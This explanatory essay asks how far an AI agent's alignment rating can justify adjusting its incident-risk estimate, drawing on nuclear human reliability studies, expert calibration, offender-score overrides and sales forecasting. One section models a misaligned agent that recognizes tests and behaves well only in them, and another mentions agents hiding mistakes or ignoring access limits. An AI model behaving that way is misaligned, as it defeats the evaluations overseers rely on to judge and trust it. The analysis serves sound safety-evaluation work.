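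In the extreme case, the reviewer rates every service with a low estimate "good" and every service with a high estimate "poor". The ratings then add no information to the estimates, so the right modifier is 1. Services rated "good" would still have fewer incidents than the others if the analysts' estimates had any predictive value, so the company could count incidents and wrongly conclude that its ratings worked. To find out what a rating adds, the company has to compare incidents among services with similar base estimates and different ratings.

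A number someone has already seen can pull their judgment toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer can also choose a rating deliberately because of the number. If the company's limit is $5 million a year and the base estimate is $10 million, a reviewer who knows that "good" multiplies the estimate by 0.3 and "fair" by 0.6 also knows that "good" will get the service approved and "fair" won't.

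The company could measure the effect by giving all reviewers the same logs but showing a random half of the reviewers a base estimate of, say, 0.2% and the other half 5%. A consistent difference between the two groups' ratings would have to come from the estimates.

### Errors that alignment evidence shares

An alignment judgment usually draws on behavioral tests, incident records, and the impressions of people who have examined the system. If an analyst gives each source its own modifier, the calculation treats them as independent. Most current AI risk models make a similar assumption about their inputs, according to Jackson and colleagues, who call it "rarely justified".

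The sources overlap because people use one to interpret another. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or real incidents, so a reviewer's impression may partly reflect the test results. The experts at their workshop also worried that developers publicize successes and leave out failures. If a developer reports few of its incidents, the short list can both lower the analysts' base estimate and lead the reviewer to write "good".

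Some researchers use language models instead of human experts to make estimates. Jackson and colleagues see a risk of circularity, because these models have the same kind of architecture as the models under assessment. An analyst who adds such a model's opinion to the test results may be adding a source with the same blind spots as the model being tested.

Another shared cause of error is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize tests, which the workshop participants raised as a concern about benchmarks. A misaligned model with this ability could behave well only during tests. It might then pass all of them for the same reason, and the transcripts would mislead a reviewer in the same way.

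Suppose an aligned agent passes each test with probability 0.9. Among misaligned agents, 80% don't recognize tests and pass each one with probability 0.3. The other 20% recognize every test and behave exactly as an aligned agent would. A randomly chosen misaligned agent then passes any one test with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. The likelihood ratio of one pass, for misalignment over alignment, is therefore 0.42 / 0.9 ≈ 0.47.

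| Tests passed, out of the same number taken | Likelihood ratio if passes were independent | Actual likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.20 |

After ten passes, an analyst who multiplied the ratios would think that the odds of misalignment had fallen by a factor of about 2,000. They have really fallen by a factor of five. More tests of the same kind can't push the ratio below 0.20, because the 20% of misaligned agents that recognize tests do as well on them as aligned agents do. (Getting from the odds of misalignment to the chance of an incident takes a further step.)

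The 20% is an assumption, and the real share would be hard to measure. A developer can count how often a model writes that it seems to be in a test. But a model may recognize a test without writing that it has, or recognize one and behave no differently. To measure the share directly, the developer would need agents already known to be misaligned.

Evidence from real work can overcome this limit if the agent can't tell when its work is monitored. A few months of closely checked real tasks might then reveal more than another hundred tests. But analysts may have already used the service's clean record to arrive at the 1%. If the reviewer then cites the same record as a reason for "good", the company has counted it twice.

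### Keeping the evidence separate

One remedy is to draw a causal diagram before multiplying anything, with arrows to each piece of evidence from whatever could have produced it. If arrows run from "recognizes tests" to both the test scores and the reviewer's rating, the two shouldn't have separate modifiers unless the second modifier accounts for the first. A Bayesian network is a diagram of this kind with probabilities attached, and Park and colleagues describe one that Groth and Swiler built for the SPAR-H factors.

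Networks require many more judgments than a list of multipliers does. If an outcome depends on eight factors with three levels each, a full table has 6,561 combinations. Jackson and colleagues point out that, even counting only pairs, five inputs have ten possible correlations and ten inputs have 45. They warn that the added quantities may be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose. The arrows can also be wrong, and researchers are still studying how the nuclear factors affect one another, for example in *Analysis of Causal Relationships in Performance Shaping Factors* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

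Merging the overlapping factors is simpler. Boring discusses Galyean's proposal to use only three factors: the individual, the organization and the environment. This would reduce double counting, but Boring objects that telling a control-room designer the "environment" is poor doesn't do much to help the designer fix it. An analyst could keep the long list for finding problems and use a short one for the arithmetic.

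However, it isn't obvious which factors to merge. Park and colleagues used a statistical method to group factors that varied together. It produced two groups from the Korean reports, both of which included complexity, and two different groups from the simulator data that didn't include it.

Conditional elicitation means asking experts directly for the last term in the Bayes formula. The analyst asks how likely the reviewer would be to give a "good" rating if the agent had already passed its tests but was still going to cause an incident, rather than asking what the rating is worth. The analyst can check the answers for consistency, because the total should be the same whether the calculation starts with the rating or the tests. But few experts have seen many agents that passed their tests and then caused serious incidents, so they may have little to base an answer on. With four sources, to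 answer the last question they have to imagine an agent that has misled the other three.

The easiest remedy is blind rating, in which the reviewer doesn't see the base estimate or anyone else's rating until the review is finished. This prevents anchoring and copying, but two blinded reviewers who read the same transcripts can still make the same mistake. Blinding also doesn't help if the base data came from services that were already well aligned. And a reviewer who needs the incident record to judge the agent can roughly work out the base estimate from it. The company could give the reviewer only logs from after the period the analysts used, so that no incident counts twice. But for an event with a 1% chance a year, a few months of new logs will usually contain no incidents.

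## Calibrating a judgment against outcomes

The agent company's 0.3 is a convention, because it comes from a table that someone at the company wrote. It could instead have come from incident records, from a few reference cases with known incident rates, or from experts whose accuracy someone had tested. If every company used 0.3 for "good", a regulator could at least compare their estimates. But agreeing on a number provides no evidence about incidents, and people may keep using it long after they have forgotten where it came from, as has happened with SPAR-H's multipliers.

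### Counting incidents

Suppose the company collects 300 service-years of records, from 300 services over one year or 100 over three. It should expect about three serious incidents at a rate of 1% a year, and about one at 0.3%. Luck can easily create or hide a difference of two incidents. There is a 20% chance of seeing one incident or none at the higher rate, and a 23% chance of seeing two or more at the lower rate. Exactly one incident is only about two and a half times as probable at 0.3% as at 1%.

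To measure the factor itself, the company has to compare services rated "good" with other services. The table assumes a true factor of 0.3 and independent incidents. The last column gives the approximate 95% range the company could calculate from typical results.

| Service-years in each group | Incidents at other services | Incidents at "good" services | Range for the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 1 | 0.03 to 3 |
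| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 0.08 to 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 30 | 0.2 to 0.45 |

Even with 1,000 service-years in each group, the company couldn't rule out that the rating was worthless. Few companies will ever have 20,000 comparable service-years, and the agents will have changed many times before anyone collects that many records.

### When nothing has happened

A record with no events is also evidence about how likely the event is. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, so after n trials with no events, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without an event, the upper limit is 0.1%.

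Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance also applies it to side effects that people report only after a drug goes on sale. This can make those side effects look more common than they are. A trial of 300 people gives a limit of 1%, even for a side effect that affects one person in 100,000. The limit depends on the size of the trial, so it is a poor estimate of how common the side effect is.

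The agent company would need 1,000 service-years without a serious incident to bring the upper limit on its serious incident rate down to 0.3% a year. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no serious incidents in that many service-years.

Tests produce trials much faster, and 3,000 tests without a harmful act give a limit of 0.1% per test. At that rate, a service that does a million tasks a year could still result in 1,000 harmful acts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before interpreting a result of zero. If the company's graders notice only half of the harmful acts, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The tests may also be less independent than they look. If they are 3,000 small variations on 60 scenarios, and the agent always behaves the same way within a scenario,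 there are effectively only 60 trials and the limit is 5%.

The limit applies only to tasks like the ones in the tests. If 2% of real tasks are unlike any of them, harm could occur in all of that 2%, so the limit for all tasks is 0.98 × 0.1% + 2%, or about 2.1%. Jackson and colleagues note that developers design most AI evaluations to be reproducible and comparable, often under simplified conditions, while risk models need inputs that reflect adaptive attackers and varied settings.

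Test trials can represent deployment if the company draws them at random from real tasks and gives the agent the same tools and permissions. If the tests are harder than real work, they can also support an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, but someone has to show that they are harder. Neither approach works if the agent recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

### Before and after a control

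The company could also compare incidents before and after it introduces a safeguard. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes this for AI agents in finance and other regulated fields. The formula is

residual risk = (1 − κ) × intrinsic risk,

where κ is the share of the risk that the controls remove. Dixon estimates it from incident counts as

κ = 1 − N_after / N_before.

In Dixon's example, a human approval process reduces unauthorized actions from 100 a year to 20, so κ is 0.8 and a fifth of the risk remains. The agent company's 0.3 corresponds to a κ of 0.7.

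With counts this large, chance is a fairly small problem. If the incidents were independent, the 95% range for κ would be about 0.68 to 0.88. But the count could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the approval process.

Companies often introduce controls after a bad year. If a company had 100 incidents in the bad year and has 60 in a normal one, the count would probably have fallen to about 60 without the control, through regression to the mean. If customers also gave the agent a quarter less work, the expected count would fall to 45. Staff might report fewer problems once a colleague has signed off on each action, and an approved action may no longer count as "unauthorized", even if it does the same damage. If 30 incidents happened after the change but the company recorded only 20 of them, κ is 1 − 30/45, or 0.33. If the developer also released a better version of the agent that year,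 0.33 is too high.

A comparison group would improve the estimate of κ. If similar services that also had a bad year went from 100 incidents to 60 without an approval process, then κ is 1 − 20/60, or 0.67. Requiring approval at a randomly chosen half of the services would be better still. Neither design corrects for unreported incidents, so someone would also have to audit a sample of tasks from both groups.

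Even an accurate κ for common incidents may not apply to rare catastrophes. Suppose 90 of the original 100 incidents were careless mistakes and the other 10 were harmful actions that looked routine. Approvers stopped 80 of the mistakes and none of the actions that looked routine. The overall κ is 0.8, but κ for the actions that looked routine is 0. If only those actions can lead to a $1 billion loss, the approval process has not reduced the risk of that loss.

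Dixon suggests estimating a separate κ for each category of risk, which would reveal this if the categories were narrow enough. But Dixon's practical method weights each category by its share of past losses, so a kind of catastrophe that has never happened gets a weight of zero. Dixon's measure of intrinsic risk also includes the average size of the worst 5% of losses, which may not fall by 80% when the number of incidents does.

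### Reference cases

The agent company could fit its scale to known cases, as SLIM analysts do, using one kind of service rated "good" and another rated "poor". It would need to know how often each kind has serious incidents, but a single incident in 300 service-years is compatible with any rate from less than 0.01% to almost 2% a year.

Reference cases are more practical for minor events. If two agents exceed their permissions in 1% and 0.1% of real tasks, the company can count enough cases to be confident of both figures, then use reviewers' ratings to place a third agent between them. To estimate the rate of serious incidents from these figures, it has to assume that serious incidents vary in the same proportion as minor ones. The approval example is a reason to doubt that, because the same control stopped most mistakes but no disguised harm.

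### Testing the experts

When analysts don't have enough records, they usually ask experts. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, is a way to find out which experts to trust. Experts answer "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Calleo (2026) explains the scoring in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

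For each seed question, an expert usually gives three values. In the expert's opinion, the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three values create four bins, and over many questions the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With N questions, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

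where each s is the share of true answers that fell in a bin and each p is the share that should have. The expert's calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first, the true answers fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times in the four bins, which gives a score of 0.68. For the second, they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. The second expert was 90% sure of each range but missed six times out of ten, which gives a score of 0.002. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. If the two are equally informative, the first gets nearly 400 times the weight of the second. In the full model, experts who score below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

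Most experts do badly on calibration tests. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyzed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts would fail a statistical test of calibration at the 5% level. Calleo points out that this test is too harsh when the questions are related. If several questions ask for the same figure in different regions, one surprise can make an expert miss them all. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In a separate analysis of 45 studies, 75% of experts scored below 0.05. That figure fell to 53% when the seed questions were assumed to contain half as much information as their number suggests.

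The differences between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to see how much performance would vary through luck alone. The real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5% of the shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

It is less clear how much the weights help. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes an early validation for scoring the weights with the model's own formula and for testing them on the same questions used to set them. Cooke and colleagues fixed the second problem by setting the weights with 80% of the questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. But Cooke and colleagues still used the model's own measure, and the improvement came from narrower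 ranges, while calibration was slightly worse than with equal weights. In Calleo's simulations, which used a different measure of error, the standard weights with an optimized cut-off did little or no better than equal weights. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19%.

Asking for ranges may matter more than weighting the experts. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle values typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as averaging their whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as using performance weights. The performance weights therefore accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle values was 533, while the middle values of the combined distributions were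 close to 200.

A few extreme guesses can dominate an average. If five reviewers think that "good" is worth 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 20, their average is 4.2. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026), a study of expert forecasts, found that such extremes are common enough that averages of single guesses get worse as more experts are added. When experts give whole distributions instead, adding more experts improves the panel's calibration.

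Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. If one reviewer is 90% sure that the factor is between 0.1 and 0.3, and another is 90% sure that it is between 0.9 and 1.1, the averaged range is 0.5 to 0.7, which both reviewers consider unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead preserves the disagreement.

### Letting experts talk

Experts can disagree because they have understood a question differently. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is designed to catch these differences in understanding. Experts research each question and privately give a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. They then see one another's answers and discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question. They don't have to agree. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. *A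 Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol to estimate how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the IDEA protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups, asked them to estimate 14 future measurements at the Great Barrier Reef, including starfish density, turtle strandings and water temperature, and later compared the answers with what happened. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved both. The paper also cites research in many fields in which experience and reputation didn't predict who would estimate well. The agent company therefore has little reason to rely on the most experienced reviewer.

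Both methods need questions whose answers can be checked. Reviewers could estimate how often an agent exceeded its permissions in logs they haven't seen, and the company could score those estimates within a day. Scoring their estimates of serious incidents would take thousands of service-years. A reviewer who is good at the first kind of estimate may well be better than average at the second, but nobody can confirm this without the incident data that the estimates were meant to replace.

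### What "low" means

Many reviewers would rather write "serious misbehavior is very unlikely" than give a number. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. The official guidelines define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. The researchers measured agreement across several such phrases by dividing the overlap between a reader's range and the official one by the total span of both. Agreement averaged 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the official numbers followed in brackets.

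The three official scales compared in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* also differ. The European Food Safety Authority defines "likely" as 66–90%, the UN's climate panel as 66–100%, and NATO as 60–90%.

These differences are small compared with the errors people make about rare events. In 24 health studies reviewed in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took "rare" to mean 10% on average, ten times the agent company's yearly chance of a serious incident.

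Professionals do little better. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), Ebert, Miller and colleagues asked people in Scotland how likely a person crossing a large, steep slope would be to trigger an avalanche at each of the scale's five danger levels. At "low" danger, the median answer was 5% among the public and 2% among professional forecasters. Ebert and colleagues used Swiss accident data to roughly estimate the real chance, averaged over all danger levels, at 0.1% per slope. The forecasters' interpretations of "triggering is likely" ranged from 8 to 64 slopes in 100.

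The forecasters also misjudged how much the risk rises from one level to the next, which is closer to what a modifier is supposed to measure. Their median answers made avalanches 8.5 times as likely at "moderate" danger as at "low", and 2.9 times as likely at "considerable" as at "moderate". A Swiss study of accidents and ski routes found that the risk rose about fourfold at each step. A table of modifiers based on the forecasters' impressions would have overstated the first step by about a factor of two, even though forecasters use the same five danger levels every winter.

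The survey's design may have contributed to this, because people answered on a slider that accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100. A forecaster who believed the chance was 0.1% could not enter it. Members of the public also gave lower estimates for "low" danger when asked for the number of avalanches per 100 slopes rather than a percentage chance. A company that wants numbers from its reviewers should ask how many services out of 10,000 would have a serious incident in a year.

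### Reporting the range

Suppose that after this work, the company is 90% sure that the factor for "good" is between 0.05 and 2. The factor could exceed 1 because customers may give a well-rated agent more access, which could make its rare failures more frequent or more damaging. With a base estimate of $10 million a year, the adjusted expected loss is then between $500,000 and $20 million. Reporting only $3 million would hide that range.

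If the calculation uses a single number, it should be the factor's average rather than 0.3. If the uncertainty is symmetric on a log scale, a factor between 0.05 and 2 has a median of 0.32 but an average of 0.59, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. The expected loss is therefore $5.9 million. If the company's limit is $5 million a year, the service passes at 0.3 but fails once the calculation includes the uncertainty. There is also about a 15% chance that the factor is above 1, in which case the rating should have raised the estimate.

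The base estimate is uncertain too. Suppose the 1% is a median, with a 90% range from 0.2% to 5%. Combining the low ends of the two ranges gives an expected loss of $100,000, and combining the high ends gives $100 million. This range is too wide unless the two errors tend to go in the same direction. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a base estimate and a factor at random from their distributions, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. If the two are independent, 90% of the results fall between about $270,000 and $37 million.

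A company with a $50 million limit could approve the service without learning more about the factor. With a $5 million limit, it would have reason to pay for more records or a better panel of experts, or to restrict the agent's access so that the decision depends less on the rating.

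## Whether adjusted estimates predict better

Even after calibrating a modifier as well as its records allow, a company may not know whether the adjusted estimate is more accurate than the base estimate. Researchers have tested adjustments in settings where outcomes are frequent enough to count, including nuclear control rooms, criminal justice and sales forecasting.

Estimates can do well on one measure and badly on another. Two reviewers who rate every service "good" agree perfectly, but their ratings can't predict which services will have larger losses. A reviewer whose estimates are all ten times too high ranks the services perfectly but gets every expected loss wrong. Estimates can also be about right on average but rank the services in the wrong order.

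In a 1992 experiment by Zimolong, 48 people ran a simulated factory under 12 combinations of motivation, workload and information. They made errors 2.9% of the time. SLIM predicted 3.7%, and THERP, the method in the 1983 handbook, predicted 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on the modifier. These predictions were all close, but when judges ranked the 12 combinations by difficulty, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the real one. The judges had no training in human reliability, so experts might have done better.

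### Tasks with known error rates

Kirwan and colleagues published the best-known test of human reliability methods in 1997. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) describes its design. Thirty practitioners each estimated the error probabilities of 30 tasks whose true values only the researchers knew. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quicker screening method.

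*Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, a study that applied HEART to drug labels, reports that 23 of 30 practitioners produced estimates that correlated significantly with the true values. On average, 72% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. None of the three methods clearly beat the others, and Bell and Holroyd note that practitioners could have used all of them more consistently.

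A factor of ten is a generous margin, since an estimate of 0.01 passes if the true value is anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1. If the errors followed a normal distribution on a log scale, only about 39% of the estimates would have been within a factor of three. For comparison, if true error probabilities were spread evenly on a log scale between 0.0001 and 1, someone who answered 0.01 every time would be within a factor of ten for half the tasks. Under that assumption, the practitioners' judgments were a limited improvement, raising the share from 50% to 72%.

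The practitioners also judged their own accuracy poorly, and were underconfident about as often as they were overconfident. Most of the tasks were routine maintenance, which excluded situations where people have to work out what has gone wrong.

### Nuclear crews in a simulator

Later researchers tested the harder kind of task. In 2014 the NRC published *The International HRA Empirical Study* (HRA is human reliability analysis), which used a full-scale control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews handled two kinds of simulated accident, each in an easy and a hard version. Thirteen teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted how likely crews were to fail at specific tasks. The staff who analysed the crews' performance didn't see these predictions.

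Even without the highest and lowest estimates for each task, the teams' estimates typically differed by a factor of about 100 for accidents where a steam generator leaked, and by a factor of ten or slightly more for accidents where the steam generators lost their water supply. No method gave consistently high or low estimates, so a regulator couldn't treat any of them as the cautious choice.

The teams did better at ranking the tasks, at least as a group. In the leak accidents, their estimates generally fell as the tasks got easier, although the estimates for the easiest tasks barely differed. Individual teams often had the tasks in the wrong order. These mistakes partly cancelled out across the group, but a company that hires one reviewer doesn't get this benefit.

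The estimated failure probabilities were often too low for the hardest tasks. When radiation readings failed during a leak, seven of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the leaking steam generator in time. Every crew failed the hardest task, but one team had put the probability of failure at 0.025. This team used ASEP, a shortened version of THERP that its developer expected to give cautious estimates. The team left diagnosis out of the calculation because it assumed that crews would understand the situation once they had opened the right procedure.

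Some of this optimism comes from the test itself, because no estimate can be too high for a task that every crew fails. But estimates for the task that half the crews failed could have been wrong in either direction, and many were too low.

The study didn't compare adjusted estimates with unadjusted ones, but a rough comparison is possible. In the hard version of the water-supply accident, two of the three steam generator level readings were wrong, and seven of ten crews started emergency cooling too late. SPAR-H's nominal probabilities, before adjustment, add up to 0.011 for one diagnosis and one action. Most teams, using various methods, estimated a failure probability above 0.1. Their estimates were still too low, but much closer to the observed rate than the nominal figure, because the analysts knew about the faulty readings.

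Another adjustment made the estimates worse. Analysts commonly assume that a crew that has failed at one step is more likely to fail at the next. Most teams therefore raised their estimates of the probability that the seven crews would fail at their second chance, which was to start cooling before the reactor core was damaged. These estimates tended to be higher than those for the first failure, but all seven crews succeeded. The NRC suggests that analysts also consider how new information and changing conditions can help a crew recover.

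With so few crews, the simulator is a poor test of estimates for rare errors. If none of 14 crews fails, the 90% range for the failure probability runs from 0.0001 to 0.13. Two teams' estimates could differ by a factor of 1,000 and both be consistent with that result.

### Several teams using the same method

Almost every team in the Halden study used a different method, so the NRC couldn't tell how much of the disagreement came from the methods and how much from the people using them. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, gave each of four methods to two or three teams, nine in all. The teams visited an American plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed the trainers. Four of the plant's crews then worked through three accidents in its simulator, though one crew did only two because of a technical problem.

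| Task | Crews that failed | Highest estimate divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the coolant pumps and start a backup pump in time | 4 of 4 | about 10 to 30 |
| Isolate a leaking steam generator after losing its water supply | 3 of 4 | about 10 to 30 |
| Start emergency cooling | 0 of 4 | about 10 to 30 |
| Isolate a leaking steam generator in a standard accident | 0 of 3 | about 1,000 |

The last row shows that teams can agree on a ranking but still disagree on the numbers. All nine teams identified the standard leak as the easiest task, but their estimates of its difficulty differed the most.

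Teams using the same method usually produced totals within about a factor of ten of each other, but often for different reasons. One team might attribute most of the risk to misunderstanding the accident, while another attributed it to mistakes in carrying out the response. Forester and colleagues call such agreement "somewhat serendipitous". The different explanations would also lead a plant to different remedies, since better instruments help operators understand the accident and simpler controls help them carry out the response.

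Small differences in judgment could have very large effects. For the coolant pump task, raising an estimated time from seven minutes to nine raised one method's failure probability from 0.01 to 1. One team using this method had estimated six minutes, and another had estimated eight and a half.

A better understanding of the accident didn't always lead to better numbers either. One of the two SPAR-H teams mapped where crews could go wrong and had a member with experience in nuclear operations. Its written analysis was better than the other team's, but its estimates didn't reflect this. Some of its multipliers seemed unreasonable for the standard leak, which crews had practised often. An alignment reviewer could likewise describe an agent's weaknesses accurately and then choose a poor modifier.

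Overall, the teams disagreed less than those in the Halden study, and their predictions seemed better. The plant visit may have helped, and among teams using one group of related methods, those that interviewed more extensively generally came closer to the crews' results. But some analysts had taken part in the earlier study and most knew its findings, so practice may also explain the improvement.

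### Overriding a score for offenders

Criminal justice provides a more direct test of a modifier, because researchers can compare the same score before and after someone changes it. Many prison and probation services use actuarial scores, which add up points for facts such as age and past convictions. The points for each fact are based on records of who reoffended. Some services let staff override the result if they think it is wrong for a particular person.

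Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2007), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, reviewed the evidence for the Canadian government, and in 2009 they published an expanded review of 118 samples with 45,398 offenders. They measured accuracy as the gap between the average scores of reoffenders and other offenders, in standard deviations. For sexual reoffending, the gap was 0.67 for actuarial scores, 0.46 when professionals considered a fixed list of factors and then used their own judgment, and 0.42 when they used unstructured judgment. Only a few studies compared actuarial scores with versions that professionals had adjusted, and in each one the adjusted scores predicted reoffending less well.

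Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo found the same in a 2012 study of more than 26,000 offenders in Ontario. Staff used overrides more often for sexual offenders, mostly to raise their risk level, and the overrides made the tool less accurate.

The staff may have known something useful despite these results. Suppose a tool rates 800 people low risk and 200 high risk, and 10% of the low group and 40% of the high group reoffend. Staff move 100 people from low to high, and 12% of those people reoffend. The people they moved are slightly riskier than the rest of the low group. But the reoffending rate in the high group falls from 40% to 31%, and the ratings become worse at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders. If we pick one of each at random and count ties as half, the chance that the reoffender has the higher rating falls from 68% to 66%.

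In this example, the staff had evidence for multiplying the risk by about 1.2, but the override multiplied it by four. The override would have improved the ranking only if the people they moved had reoffended at a higher rate than the whole group's 16%. To justify the high rating as an absolute estimate, 40% of them would have had to reoffend.

### Changing a sales forecast

Evidence from business is more favorable to human judgment. Many companies use software to forecast sales of each product, and planners then adjust the forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 of these forecasts with actual sales at four supply-chain companies, enough to separate the adjustments that helped from those that didn't.

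At three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to produce greater improvements, while smaller ones often made the forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones. Upward adjustments were also more likely to be in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues took as a sign of optimism.

The difference between large and small changes probably comes from the planners' reasons for making them. In Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues' *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), the typical forecast comes from a simple statistical method that uses only past sales. Such a method can't anticipate next month's advertising campaign or the loss of a major customer, so a planner who knows about one of these has a good reason to make a large change. A 3% change may just be a reaction to random variation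 in recent sales. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, concluded that planners at the four companies made too many adjustments.

However, large adjustments aren't better in themselves. The overrides in the offender example were large too. When planners choose the size of each change, a large one suggests they know something important. But the agent company's table applies the same large reduction to every service rated "good", whether the reviewer found strong evidence or merely found nothing alarming.

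An adjustment in the right direction can also make a forecast worse if it is too large. Suppose the software forecasts 1,000 sales and the company makes 1,100. Raising the forecast to 1,150 reduces the error from 100 to 50, but raising it to 1,250 increases the error to 150. An adjustment helps only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the original error.

For the agent company, multiplying by 0.3 therefore brings the estimate closer to the truth only if the right modifier is below 0.65, halfway between 0.3 and 1. In the earlier case where 80% of the services in the base data were already "good", the right modifier was 0.68 and the true expected loss was $6.8 million. The unadjusted estimate of $10 million is $3.2 million too high, and the adjusted estimate of $3 million is $3.8 million too low. The company would get a closer estimate by ignoring the rating, even though "good"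 services have far fewer incidents than others.

Fildes and colleagues found that upward adjustments to sales forecasts did worse than downward ones. A favorable alignment modifier lowers a risk estimate, but it is more like the upward sales adjustments because it moves the estimate towards what a developer hopes for, just as raising a forecast does for a planner who hopes for high sales. In the offender studies, staff often erred towards caution, perhaps because they expected more blame for underestimating the risk of someone who reoffended than for overestimating the risk of someone who didn't. The direction of the error may depend on which mistake has worse consequences for the person making the adjustment.

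### Information and feedback

These results suggest that adjustments help when the judge has relevant information the formula lacks and gets feedback on earlier adjustments. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good. Sales planners who knew about unusual events could improve on software that saw only past sales, and nuclear analysts who knew about faulty readings could improve on a nominal probability. Offender scores, by contrast, already include many of the facts staff would consider, such as a long criminal record, so staff who raise a score because of that record count it twice.

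Information can show that an estimate should change without showing by how much. In the US study, two teams using ASEP heard the same things from trainers about the crews' experience. For one task, the first team gave the crews little credit for experience because the accident was so difficult, and estimated a high chance of misdiagnosis, while the second gave them credit and estimated a low chance. Feedback on many similar cases could have taught both teams how much to adjust their estimates for experience.

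The evidence that feedback helps is less direct. Sales planners can find out within weeks or months whether they were right, while prison staff may wait years to learn whether someone reoffended, if they learn at all. But these jobs also differ in many other ways, and none of the studies gave feedback to one group of judges and withheld it from another. Feedback also isn't enough by itself, since the planners kept making optimistic adjustments despite it. Fildes and colleagues built statistical models to correct for this bias. If a company's records show that upward adjustments are usually twice as large as they should be, it can halve them. To do this, it needs to have kept both the original and the adjusted forecasts.

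### What alignment assessors know and find out

Alignment assessors partly meet the information condition. A reviewer who reads transcripts of an agent's work may notice that it hides its mistakes or ignores limits on its access. The incident rate for similar services doesn't include this information. The reviewer has less to add if the analysts have already used the same transcripts, or if the agent recognizes tests and behaves well during them.

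Assessors get almost no feedback on serious incidents. A run of 100 service-years without one among services rated "good" is only twice as likely if their yearly risk is 0.3% as it is if the rating is worthless and the risk is 1%. Such a run is therefore weak evidence for the ratings, though a reviewer may feel that it has confirmed them.

Acting on a rating can also make it hard to tell whether the rating was correct. If a reviewer rates an agent "poor" and the company restricts its access, a year without incidents might mean that the restrictions worked or that the agent was never dangerous. Prisons face the same problem when they hold someone because of a high risk score. Finding out would require releasing the person or leaving the agent unrestricted, which may be too dangerous.

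Minor misbehavior is common enough for the company to test reviewers' adjustments as well as its estimates. It could ask reviewers to adjust a base forecast of how many times each of 50 agents will exceed its permissions in the next month. It would record both forecasts and check which was closer to the actual count, separately for upward and downward adjustments and for large and small ones. Within a few months, it would know whether its reviewers improve these forecasts. An improvement would be useful evidence about their judgment, though only for minor events, while a failure to improve them would leave the company little reason to trust their adjustments for serious incidents.

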